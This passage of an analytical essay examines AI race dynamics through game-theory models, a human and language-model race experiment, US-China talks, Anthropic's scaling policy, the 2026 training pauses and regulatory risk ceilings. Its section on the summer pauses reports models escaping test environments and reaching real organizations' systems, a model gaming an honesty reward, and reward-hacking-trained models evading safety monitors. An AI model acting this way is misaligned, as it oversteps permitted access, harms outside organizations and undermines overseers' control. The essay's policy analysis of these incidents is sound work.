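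Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that when the number of firms exceeds a critical level, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Staying out would not protect a firm from a disaster that another firm causes, so it may as well try to win. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it makes AGI safer if the number of firms is below the critical level and more dangerous if it is above. A government that limited resources in an industry of two or three labs could therefore slow the labs down but raise the risk.

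Competition can even make firms deploy too slowly. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that have two periods in which to deploy. A firm that deploys in the first period gains market share and reveals whether its technology is safe. A firm that waits can run imperfect tests and learn from its rival's experience, because their technologies are similar. If the rival's product proves dangerous, the firm that waited has avoided an expensive mistake.

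When the probability that a technology is unsafe is low, the firms deploy earlier than would maximize their joint profit. At higher risk, each hopes the other will go first, and too few deploy. At very high risk, neither deploys early, which is also best for them jointly. A larger first-mover advantage and greater similarity between the technologies each make premature deployment more likely.

Waiting for a rival to test the product makes sense when people can survive a failure and undo it. Choi and colleagues assume that a firm can withdraw an unsafe system after the first period and so prevent further harm. But if an AI escaped human control, nobody would be left to learn from the failure. So their model fits the release of a new medical or financial AI better than the launch of superintelligence.

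### People and language models in race games

All of these models assume that players work out their best replies correctly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people actually play. They analyzed the choices of 338 people recruited online and matched in pairs. In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split the prize.

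Unsafe choices created a risk of losing everything, but only for a player who won or tied. The risk equaled the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

Equilibrium play should change sharply between 60 and 90 percent risk. Two players who always choose Unsafe expect 27 points each at 60 percent and 7 at 90 percent. Against a rival who always chooses Unsafe, a player who starts with Safe and then copies the rival's last move will lose the race but keep about 17 points. Starting with Safe therefore lowers the player's expected score at 60 percent risk but raises it at 90 percent. At standard settings, Fernández Domingos and Han's theoretical model predicts Unsafe play 98 percent of the time at 60 percent risk and 2 percent of the time at 90 percent risk.

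The participants showed no significant difference between those two levels. Their attitudes to risk, which the researchers measured beforehand, didn't predict their choices either. Both findings contradicted the researchers' preregistered hypotheses.

The rival's last move mattered much more. Among players who had just chosen Safe in a level race, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were nearly twice as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. This correlation comes from an exploratory analysis, but it appeared in every version that included the rival's move. The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. After both players had chosen Safe, being a step ahead went with about 26 percent lower odds of choosing Unsafe, but this was barely significant in one version and not significant in another. For a player who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, being ahead went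 with slightly higher odds of choosing Unsafe again.

Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to seven language models and collected 60 records of play from each. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. GPT-5-nano did so 17 percent of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22 percent, Claude Opus 5 33 percent, GPT-5.4-nano 54 percent, and the three Gemini models between 73 and 83 percent. Most models repeated a few patterns of play, while people used all eleven patterns the researchers identified.

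A model can have a low rate of Unsafe choices without understanding the danger. The researchers gave a separate comprehension test to an eighth, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but it updated the state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 percent. Its rate of Unsafe choices varied between zero and about 33 percent depending on the story used to present the same game. So language models are a poor substitute for human subjects in forecasting what labs will do.

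The human results are more useful, though people playing online for small sums may not act like company boards, and the loser of this game is never harmed by the winner's accident. In the equilibrium models, players hold back only if they react both to their rivals and to the size of the danger. The participants clearly reacted to their rivals but hardly reacted to the size of the danger. If lab leaders behave similarly, a rise in danger past one of Fudenberg and Koh's cutoffs may not slow anyone down by itself, and a single visible burst of speed could set off a race that the payoffs do not make inevitable.

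### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026. At their first meeting, in Beijing in May, they discussed limits on AI but signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). In September they agreed to set up a channel for AI safety. The White House said they had also agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

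Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they discussed superintelligence without defining it. In its account of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI, according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026). The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But Trump rejected global regulation while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

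None of these commitments limits how fast either country develops AI or lets one side inspect the other's unreleased systems. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, they do not shorten the lag before a rival notices a burst of speed. A safety channel could still help if the two governments used it to share evidence of accidents, since both might then take the risk of losing control of AI more seriously.

The military agreement could matter indirectly. If neither country hands military decisions to AI, losing the race becomes less frightening, and W falls. In the worked example, lowering W from 1 to 0.7 means the laggard would match a pause at a C of 1.7 instead of 2.8. But each side would have to believe the other was keeping the agreement in its secret military systems, where compliance is about the hardest to check.

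*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists AI chips among the unresolved disputes. This dispute could work against a mutual pause, because export limits that widen the American lead would make the United States more willing to pause and China less willing. China, which is probably behind, would also need more trust than the United States. In the worked example, it would have to be 86 percent sure that the United States would really stop, and the talks have so far given it no way to check.

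## What one lab should do: Anthropic's policy and the training pauses of 2026

Governments have not yet set a common rule for AI labs, so each lab must decide how careful to be while its rivals choose their own speed. Anthropic adopted a written policy for this, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 and rewrote it in February 2026, largely because of what its rivals might do. That summer, Anthropic and OpenAI each paused part of their training after their models broke into other organizations' computers.

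### From a promise to a plan

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the original policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. The safeguards came in levels, and a model that crossed a capability threshold required the next level. Anthropic defined the lower levels in detail but left the higher ones mostly undefined. It activated the third level, ASL-3, in May 2025.

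When it rewrote the policy, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons why this had stopped working. First, the thresholds were ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. Second, governments had moved more slowly than it had hoped. Third, a single company might be unable to meet the highest levels. The research organization RAND describes its top standard for protecting a model against theft as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have filled in the blank levels with easy requirements, but decided that this would defeat the purpose of the levels.

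Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) adds the argument that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. This is the lone pause from the invented example at the start. Whether it would do harm depends on how careful the next lab is, which the policy doesn't estimate. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation had not yet arisen.

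The policy now has two lists, one of what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what others do, and one of what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| What AI can do | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve its ASL-3 protections | A strong argument that neither use nor theft of the model makes catastrophe much more likely |
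| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Extend those protections to more uses and advise policymakers | The same argument, but good enough to cover well-funded attackers |
| Sabotage important work that people trust it with | Report on its models' abilities and tendencies, and on its monitoring | A strong argument that AI won't commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
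| Automate AI research | Ambitious security projects, logs of all critical development work, alignment tests, and reports with outside review | A strong argument that the model is safe even from state-backed thieves and company insiders, and has no dangerous goals |

Anthropic expects to meet the industry standard in the first and third rows. It makes no such forecast for new weapons or automated research, the most dangerous areas, so the two lists differ most there.

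Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months. It may find that systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry but want to go ahead anyway, partly because rivals would create much of that risk without it. The report must then compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with those of its rivals, explain how the comparison affected the decision, and describe what Anthropic has done to warn the public and press for regulation. If the argument about rivals plays a major role in the decision, the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, must all approve it.

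This comes close to a written decision analysis for one actor, and it includes the forecast of rivals that a planner's model leaves out. But every lab can use the same argument. If four labs each take the other three as given, each can conclude that its own contribution is small, and none slows down. The competitors in Tan's model ignore the size of the catastrophe for the same reason. A skeptical outsider could challenge this reasoning, but the policy requires outside review only if a report covers a model that can automate AI research and leaves out important information, or if the Trust asks for it.

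Anthropic has since revised the policy four times:

- In April it stated more clearly that it may pause in any circumstances, even when the policy does not require it.
- Later that month it gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews and to approve the reviewers.
- In May it redefined the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons.
- In July it changed the threshold for automated research, and reduced the number of employees who must see the complete Risk Reports from all regular staff to at least 200.

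The July version is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Some of Anthropic's promises about rivals apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the policy's new research threshold. In February the test was whether a model could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. A model now crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also crossed if the pace of overall AI progress doubles, probably because of automation, and looks likely to increase further. Automation does not count if it only offsets a slowdown from other causes.

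In November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported a finding that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before. This speedup alone does not cross the policy's threshold, because the policy measures progress against the fastest long period before AI contributed much to research. But it suggests that Anthropic may be close to the threshold, and Anthropic itself judges whether it has crossed it.

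### Three promises about rivals

Appendix A of the policy contains the promises that depend on competitors.

| Situation | What Anthropic must have evidence of | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is ahead | It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and no competitor is close to one | To delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
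| Its competitors are careful | Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make that argument | To match or exceed their overall level of risk reduction, delaying for as long as that takes |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | The safeguard is significantly better, and Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

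Anthropic's promise to use a lead corresponds to the pause by a front-runner that Bostrom found relatively attractive. Its promise to match careful competitors is a form of conditional cooperation, like copying a rival's pause in the model of two states. Neither promise covers the case that race models describe, in which several labs are close together and at least one is careless, so Anthropic has not promised to delay there.

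Even outside a close race, these promises may rarely take effect. Suppose Anthropic has four relevant competitors, each with a 70 percent chance of being careful, independently of the others. All four are careful only 24 percent of the time. If Anthropic can get strong evidence about each careful competitor only half the time, the promise to match them takes effect in 1.5 percent of cases. Labs probably become careful together, in response to the same laws and accidents, so the true figure should be higher, but Anthropic is still free to continue whenever the evidence is unclear.

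The promise to match careful competitors has another weakness. If every lab made it, they could all be careless without breaking it. For that to change, one lab would have to become careful before the promise required it to. An offer to stop together would avoid this problem. Anthropic came closer to making one in June, when it wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

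In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organization GovAI argues that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't follow in practice. It thinks that whether the change does good overall will depend on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies react. It welcomes the Risk Reports, though they still rely largely on Anthropic's account of itself, and worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. GovAI is right that a promise has little effect on rivals if they expect the lab to break it. But the old promise put the burden on whoever wanted to go ahead, because they would have had to break or rewrite a public commitment. Under the new one, the burden in a close race falls on whoever wants to stop, because going ahead is the default.

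### What stopped in the summer of 2026

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, argues that the world should have the option of a coordinated pause. Several well-resourced labs in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would need to verify that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree in advance on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides. One lab could pause immediately, but this "accomplishes much less", because it changes which lab leads without giving the world a way to deliberate. Gan's model supports the comparison. In it, one lab's near-stop achieves about a quarter of what a common rule does, which can still be worth having if the full benefit is large.

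Within three months, Anthropic and OpenAI had each paused some of their own training. The first problems became public on July 20, when OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) disclosed that the company had suspended limited internal use of a model built for long tasks, because the model failed in ways that earlier tests had not caught. The next day OpenAI reported that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

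Anthropic then went through the records of more than 141,000 runs of its own hacking tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three cases in which Claude models had gained access to real organizations' systems. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, so the models did not have to break out of it. On August 4 the UK AI Security Institute reported another incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions online during a test that deliberately gave it internet access.

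OpenAI described its pause in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026), and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026). Both pauses affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practices tasks and earns rewards for success.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for unreleased models, and hacking tests of those models |
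| For how long | Two weeks | Several weeks for the training; more briefly for internal tests |
| What changed | Stronger isolation for code that models write, less access to the internet, and wider monitoring | Automatic blocking of escape attempts, stronger isolation for risky tests, and new rules for outside testers |
| What was still on hold | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run, and many tasks involving its Astra model | Some high-risk environments that needed manual review or better monitoring |

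OpenAI said it slowed down because of the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework. Right after the incident, it stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It then examined each kind of work separately before letting that work resume. Under its new monitoring system, detectors check the model's internal activity at every step and pass suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators. If staff cannot rule out a serious violation within 30 minutes of an alert, they are expected to pause the activity.

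Anthropic concluded that it had relied on a single layer of defense, the setup of the test environment. Its new monitor blocks a suspicious action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic had to modify the version used in training so that models would not learn to evade the monitor. Outside testers must now check that the environment is sealed, have the model try to escape under close supervision, and confirm that the task is possible. A model facing an impossible task is more likely to look for a way around the limits.

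Anthropic had already interrupted its work twice that year. In February it discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after the model began writing notes to an imaginary reviewer and gaming a reward meant to encourage honesty. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in over 10 percent of the environments in use.

An experiment supports Anthropic's view that bad training environments were part of the cause of the July incidents. Researchers trained a model on 80 real environments in which models could earn rewards by cheating. In simulated tests, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tried to get around safety monitoring. The same model before this training, and several released Claude models, did nothing as severe. This shows that such environments can produce dangerous behavior, but not how much they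 contributed to the July incidents.

### The pauses as decisions

A lab that has just discovered an incident can continue as before, look for the cause while training continues, pause the affected work until it has investigated, or stop until its rivals stop too. How long it should pause depends on how much is lost with each week of delay and what the lab is likely to find.

Neither company published an estimate of how much lead it lost, though OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays". In Gan's model, with three equal labs and his usual settings, a lab that falls two weeks behind loses about 1.3 percent of its expected value, nearly all of it because it is less likely to win the prize. This is a rough figure, and probably too high for a pause that stops only part of a lab's training.

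Suppose the lab thinks there is a 30 percent chance that its training environments contain a serious flaw. If nobody repairs it, the flaw will cause an accident that costs the lab a fifth of its value. If there is a flaw, a two-week search would have an 80 percent chance of finding it, and staff could then repair it. Apart from the 1.3 percent, these numbers are invented.

| Choice | Expected loss, as a share of the lab's value |
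|---|---|
| Carry on as before | 6.0% |
| Search while training continues, with a 10% chance that an existing flaw causes the accident within two weeks | 2.0% |
| The same, with a 40% chance | 3.3% |
| Pause for two weeks and search | 2.5% |
| Pause, then take two more weeks if the search finds nothing | 2.9% |

Searching is clearly better than carrying on, but whether to pause during the search is less clear. The figures for searching without a pause account for having to repeat two weeks of training if the flaw turns up, as Anthropic had to repeat three days in February. Pausing is better only if the flaw, assuming it exists, has more than about a 22 percent chance of causing the accident during those two weeks. This is a good reason to stop only the most dangerous work, which is roughly what both companies did.

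A longer pause does worse because the most useful discoveries tend to come early. If two weeks of searching find nothing, the chance that there is a flaw falls from 30 percent to about 8 percent. Even if another two weeks would find half of the remaining flaws, the lab would save only 0.8 percent of its value and lose 1.3 percent.

A short pause can therefore be right for a lab whose rivals keep going, even if a long one is not. During a short pause the lab repairs its own systems, which works whatever its rivals do, and it will rarely lose a lead of several months in two weeks. The benefits of a pause of a year or more would have to come mainly from safety research, which progresses slowly, while rivals go on building dangerous systems and a less careful one may take the lead. If the lab also counts harm to outsiders, a short pause becomes worthwhile at lower levels of risk. A long pause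 might too, but only if the rivals who move ahead are careful enough.

The value of information from a search depends on whether anyone acts on it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and escaping their test environments. Anthropic admits that its reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about training environments as false alarms. Both companies already had useful information, and a pause gave their staff time to act on it.

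Some of what the companies learned also helped their rivals. Anthropic found its three incidents because OpenAI had disclosed its own, so OpenAI's report was worth more to the world than to OpenAI. The incidents also gave both labs a reason to stop at about the same time. When a rival loses the same two weeks, a lab's position in the race hardly changes, and its loss from the pause falls from 1.3 percent to about 0.1 percent. Accidents that reveal a shared weakness can therefore lead several labs to slow down together without any agreement.

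Lasting repairs such as monitoring may shrink a lab's lead more than the pauses did. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing used by the work it monitors. A lab with no spare compute that monitored all its research would lose about two months of work every year. The true loss is smaller because monitoring covers only some of the work, but it continues as long as the monitoring does. A lab under pressure from rivals therefore has a reason to weaken the monitoring once the incident is no longer in the news.

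In *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan 2026), Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, calls the pauses a good first step. But he wants predictable, verifiable slowing instead of case-by-case decisions, and says serious preventive controls still seem to be missing. Predictability would help rivals as well as the public, since the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model hold back only if they can see others doing so. Anthropic has taken a step toward outside checking by letting the testing group METR investigate its incidents, under an initial eight-week agreement that Anthropic says gives METR wide access to records and employees.

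### The pacing letter and Amodei's plan

More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter that summer, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier AI development if necessary. The signers included Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Nolan reports that Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter within hours. The companies attribute the training pauses to the incidents, which are enough to explain why the work stopped, though some people in the industry credited the letter.

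Anthropic distinguishes between pacing inside a company, which means putting safety ahead of speed when the two conflict, and pacing across the industry, which needs coordination that outsiders can verify. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, combines them in a plan with three steps:

- Each frontier lab gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
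- Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law requires it.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking the difficulty of verification seriously.

Bringing in outside evaluators is the only one of these measures that a lab can take alone, and Anthropic committed to it without waiting for others. It has since begun working with some evaluators, and the White House Accord encourages similar arrangements across the industry. Evaluators inside Anthropic can show its rivals that it is keeping its promises, but under Appendix A Anthropic needs to know whether its rivals are careful, which these evaluators can't tell it. The arrangement will therefore be much more useful if other labs adopt it.

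Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous AI. Today's models can deceive, cheat and attack computer systems, so researchers can study those problems directly. His reasoning resembles Bostrom's advice to hurry at first and pause late, when safety work is most productive. Amodei believes even one or two extra years before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger. But no single lab can give the world that much time, so this is an argument for the coordinated steps.

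Critics doubt that the labs should be in charge of this. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei wrote. A rule that slows every lab equally tends to keep the leader in front. Amodei's proposal could still be good for the world, but it's weak evidence that Anthropic would give up its advantage.

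A second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), argued in November that the world must slow AI development, but called stopping it infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve future models. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the wait could grow over time. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei also disclosed a delay in training.

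A fourteen-day wait delays Anthropic's research by less than fourteen days, because Anthropic can keep using its older models for the same work. If a new model makes research twice as fast as the old one, two weeks without it delays progress by one week. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that AI might need six more generations of Claude to reach extreme capabilities once it begins improving itself. The waiting periods would then delay Anthropic by about six weeks in total. Under the learning curve in Gan's model, six more weeks of safety work would lower the later hazard by about 11 percent.

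Häggström compares AI development to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon and says that the driver must stop rather than slow down a little. A global planner could stop all AI development, but Anthropic can stop only its own. The criticism is still relevant to the choices Anthropic has, since the company had just paused some of its training for several weeks and remained one of the leading labs. The strongest argument for the 14-day wait is that it gives researchers time to test a new model before it helps build the next one. As with the pauses, that time is much more useful if a bad result can extend the wait.

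### What the labs may agree

A lab may normally slow its own work whenever it likes, but agreeing with competitors to slow down is harder because US antitrust law restricts deals between rivals that limit what they produce. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that these restrictions might prevent the coordinated, verified pause that Anthropic proposed in June. Amodei also acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support.

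Karpf notes that the chief executives of OpenAI and SpaceX, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, responded favorably to Amodei's plan. But the legal risk of turning such support into an agreement can change what a lab should do. In the invented example at the start, an altruistic lab's best move was to offer to pause if the others did, with an expected net gain of 1.0 point. If the legal risk of making the offer outweighs that gain, the lab should not make it, even though the general pause would still be worth 8 points to the world. The risk could also make rivals less willing to accept, which would reduce the offer's expected gain even before the lab's own legal risk is subtracted.

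The law lets each lab pause for its own reasons, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in August, and publish what it learns about safety. US courts have also long protected companies that jointly ask the government for a rule, even one that would reduce competition, so a request like the pacing letter is legally safer than a private deal. If the government sets a limit, labs can obey it without an agreement with one another.

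## What a regulator can promise: risk ceilings and deadlines

Antitrust law makes it hard for labs to agree on a limit among themselves, but a government can set one. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* argues that no single lab should decide how fast AI advances. A regulator that makes this decision can bind every lab in its own country but none abroad. It also has to write the rule before anyone knows how much protection a year of safety research provides. A strict limit on danger causes little delay if the research is productive, but if the research is weak, the limit could hold up development for years while a foreign rival moves ahead.

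### Four rules for slowing a lab

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, offers four rules that the US government could impose, roughly from the easiest to the hardest:

- A temporary pause on improving models. In the simplest version, companies must use all their compute to serve customers.
- Minimum shares of compute, for example 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety research, which leaves 5 percent for making models more capable.
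- A lag on the models that companies use for AI research. They could use only models that finished training at least, say, nine months earlier. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a much milder version.
- A cap on risk. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government would set a maximum, for example 1 percent a month.

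In the project's view, the cap would be the best option if done well, because it rewards slowing down only when that makes AI safer. A company that caught its model sabotaging research could withdraw the model, which might help more than training the next one slowly. But a cap of 1 percent a month is very loose. US aviation rules allow a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. The proposed cap is about 14,000 times higher per hour, and the accident would be much worse.

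### Testing two promises together

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks whether a regulator can make two promises at once. A risk ceiling limits the monthly hazard. A deadline limits how many months late any level of capability may arrive, so that a rival does not overtake. The setting is the same 18-month takeoff as in his race model, with a 75 percent catastrophe probability at full speed, but the rival appears only as the deadline. The hazard in any month is

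[h(F) + k(F) × f] × e^(−S)

where F is the capability of the best model, f is the speed at which F rises, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. The term h(F) is the danger of having a model of that capability in the world for a month, and k(F) is the danger of each step beyond it. A pause removes the second danger while it lasts but not the first. Each addition of about 0.69 to S halves both.

Safety knowledge grows at a rate of *a* × 0.086 × *y* per month. The productivity *a* is unknown, and is scaled so that 1 is the value Gan fits to the AI Futures Project's forecasts. The multiplier *y* rises with the share of compute used for safety research, but with diminishing returns, so raising that share from the usual 5 percent to 100 percent makes knowledge grow only 2.74 times as fast.

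Gan's ceiling is 4.9 percent a month for three companies together, or about 1.6 percent each. Without any safety knowledge, merely holding the final model would carry a hazard 57 times that high, so the labs need about 5.8 halvings. With all compute in safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months at the fitted productivity, and all of them take about 17.2 months. The deadline allows 30 months, which is 18 at full speed plus a year of delay. Both promises therefore need a productivity of at least

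17.2/30 ≈ 0.57

of the fitted value. If the regulator can't rule out a lower productivity, no rule can guarantee both promises. Pausing, slowing down or changing the order of the research doesn't help, because the labs have to produce the knowledge and cannot produce it any faster. Passing the test isn't enough either, since a lab that spends everything on safety never builds the final model.

### Learn first, then catch up

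Gan's solution is for the lab to spend the first year entirely on safety research and then follow its original development path a year late. Because the lab's compute quadruples during that year, it can then run its original research program with 12.5 percent of its compute instead of 50, and the other 87.5 percent stays in safety research.

With this plan, the regulator can keep both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value. The threshold is higher than 0.57 mainly because the last steps forward are as dangerous as holding the final model, which requires one more halving, and partly because some compute goes to development. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan's results don't show whether any rule works.

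At a research productivity of 0.69, the plan leaves an 8 percent probability of catastrophe. Gan compares this with 75 percent at full speed, but the 75 percent assumes the higher, fitted productivity. His formulas give a risk of about 88 percent at full speed with a productivity of 0.69. At the fitted productivity, the plan leaves a 2 percent risk.

Under the plan, customers lose 13 percent of the value they would have received from AI services over five years. They receive nothing for the first 30 months, but the five-year loss is small because compute keeps doubling, so most of the value comes near the end. A real company would have to pay for a 32-fold increase in compute with no sales, and it is hard to see who would lend it the money. A regulator who could rule out any productivity below the fitted value could choose a gentler version, with 7.5 months of learning and then 39 percent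 of compute for customers. Customers would then lose 4.1 percent of the five-year value, and the remaining risk would be 8 percent. It would therefore be useful to measure how much safety research reduces danger and how well its results carry over to stronger models.

The growth in compute that makes catching up easier also makes cheating more dangerous. After the year of learning, a lab that went back to its usual research share would finish in about 11 months instead of 18. *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, from the research group Forethought, makes this objection to the AI Futures Project's separate plan for an international slowdown, arguing that unused compute and banned techniques pile up and that a project that broke the rules could have superintelligence within a week.

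### Which numbers are judgments

Every number in Gan's example depends on the forecasts, though his algebra does not. The AI Futures Project supplied the 18-month takeoff and the 75 percent risk as illustrations, and the year of delay as a rough estimate. The productivity is fitted to the project's estimate that a regime of outside risk assessment would cut the risk to about 40 percent. Gan interprets that regime as a 12-month pause at the start. He chose the returns to safety compute, also as an illustration.

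The 40 percent figure deserves the most scrutiny. If the forecasters had expected the same year to reduce the risk from 75 percent only to 55 percent, refitting Gan's formulas with the same ceiling would show that learn-then-catch-up fails. At about 59 percent, the regulator could not keep both promises under any rule. Probably no one could tell 40 from 59 percent in advance.

When Gan reruns the example with a full-speed risk of 25, 10 or 5 percent instead of 75, the two thresholds stay at 0.57 and 0.69, but only because he lowers the ceiling in proportion. A law would more likely set a fixed ceiling. If the ceiling stayed at 4.9 percent and the full-speed risk were 25 percent, the lower threshold would fall to about 0.35. If the law instead used the project's ceiling of 1 percent per company and the full-speed risk were 75 percent, the lower threshold would rise to about 0.64.

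The year of delay is also uncertain. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by four to eight months. It arrives at a year only because Chinese developers learn so much from American models that they would slow down if the United States stopped. If the delay is eight months, the two thresholds are about 0.66 and 0.82. If it is four months, they are 0.78 and 1.03, so the plan would need research to be slightly more productive than the fitted value. Even if a year is right, China would catch up just as American development resumed.

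A takeoff of 36 months lowers the thresholds to 0.50 and 0.59 but raises the loss to 43 percent of five-year services. If half of what researchers learn from early models no longer applies to the final ones, the plan requires a productivity of 1.07. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives reasons to expect slower growth in compute, such as the years it takes to build data centers, but slower growth would matter less. In a version of Gan's model where all the danger comes from holding models, having compute double every 12 months instead of every six widens the gap between the thresholds only from 3 to 7 percent.

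### A guarantee is not the same as the best policy

Gan's regulator wants a promise that holds even at the lowest productivity it can't rule out. A planner who maximizes expected welfare would assign a probability to each productivity and accept bad results in some cases for a better average. The two can disagree sharply. This table gives the catastrophe probability under each rule when the rule uses a year of delay at the fitted productivity. Racing has a 75 percent risk of catastrophe in every column. The half and quarter entries in the first row come from applying Gan's formulas, and the rest come from his simulations.

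| Rule | Fitted productivity | Half | A quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn first, then catch up | 2% | 13% | 35% |
| Minimum compute shares | 16% | 40% | 60% |
| Pause, with research compute moved to safety | 20% | 40% | 54% |
| Pause, with all compute for customers | 63% | 67% | 69% |
| Lag on models used for research | 68% | 81% | 87% |
| Risk ceiling, met by slowing down at the limit | 65% | 82% | 95% |

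At half the fitted productivity, no rule can guarantee that Gan's risk ceiling and deadline are both met. Learning first still cuts the risk from 75 percent to about 13 percent, though it takes a year longer. In Bostrom's model, about 2.5 percent of the people alive today die in a year, so his planner would readily accept the delay. A regulator would make a serious mistake if it gave up because it couldn't guarantee both the ceiling and the deadline.

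The last row shows the opposite mistake. A lab that slows down only when it reaches the ceiling spends many extra months with dangerous models, and if its safety research is weak, the harm from those months outweighs the benefit of the lower monthly hazard. At half the fitted productivity, the lab also falls 25 months behind instead of 12. A monthly ceiling provides less protection than it appears to, since a hazard of 4.9 percent a month for 30 months adds up to a 77 percent chance of catastrophe. A limit on the total risk over the whole takeoff would directly restrict that overall chance.

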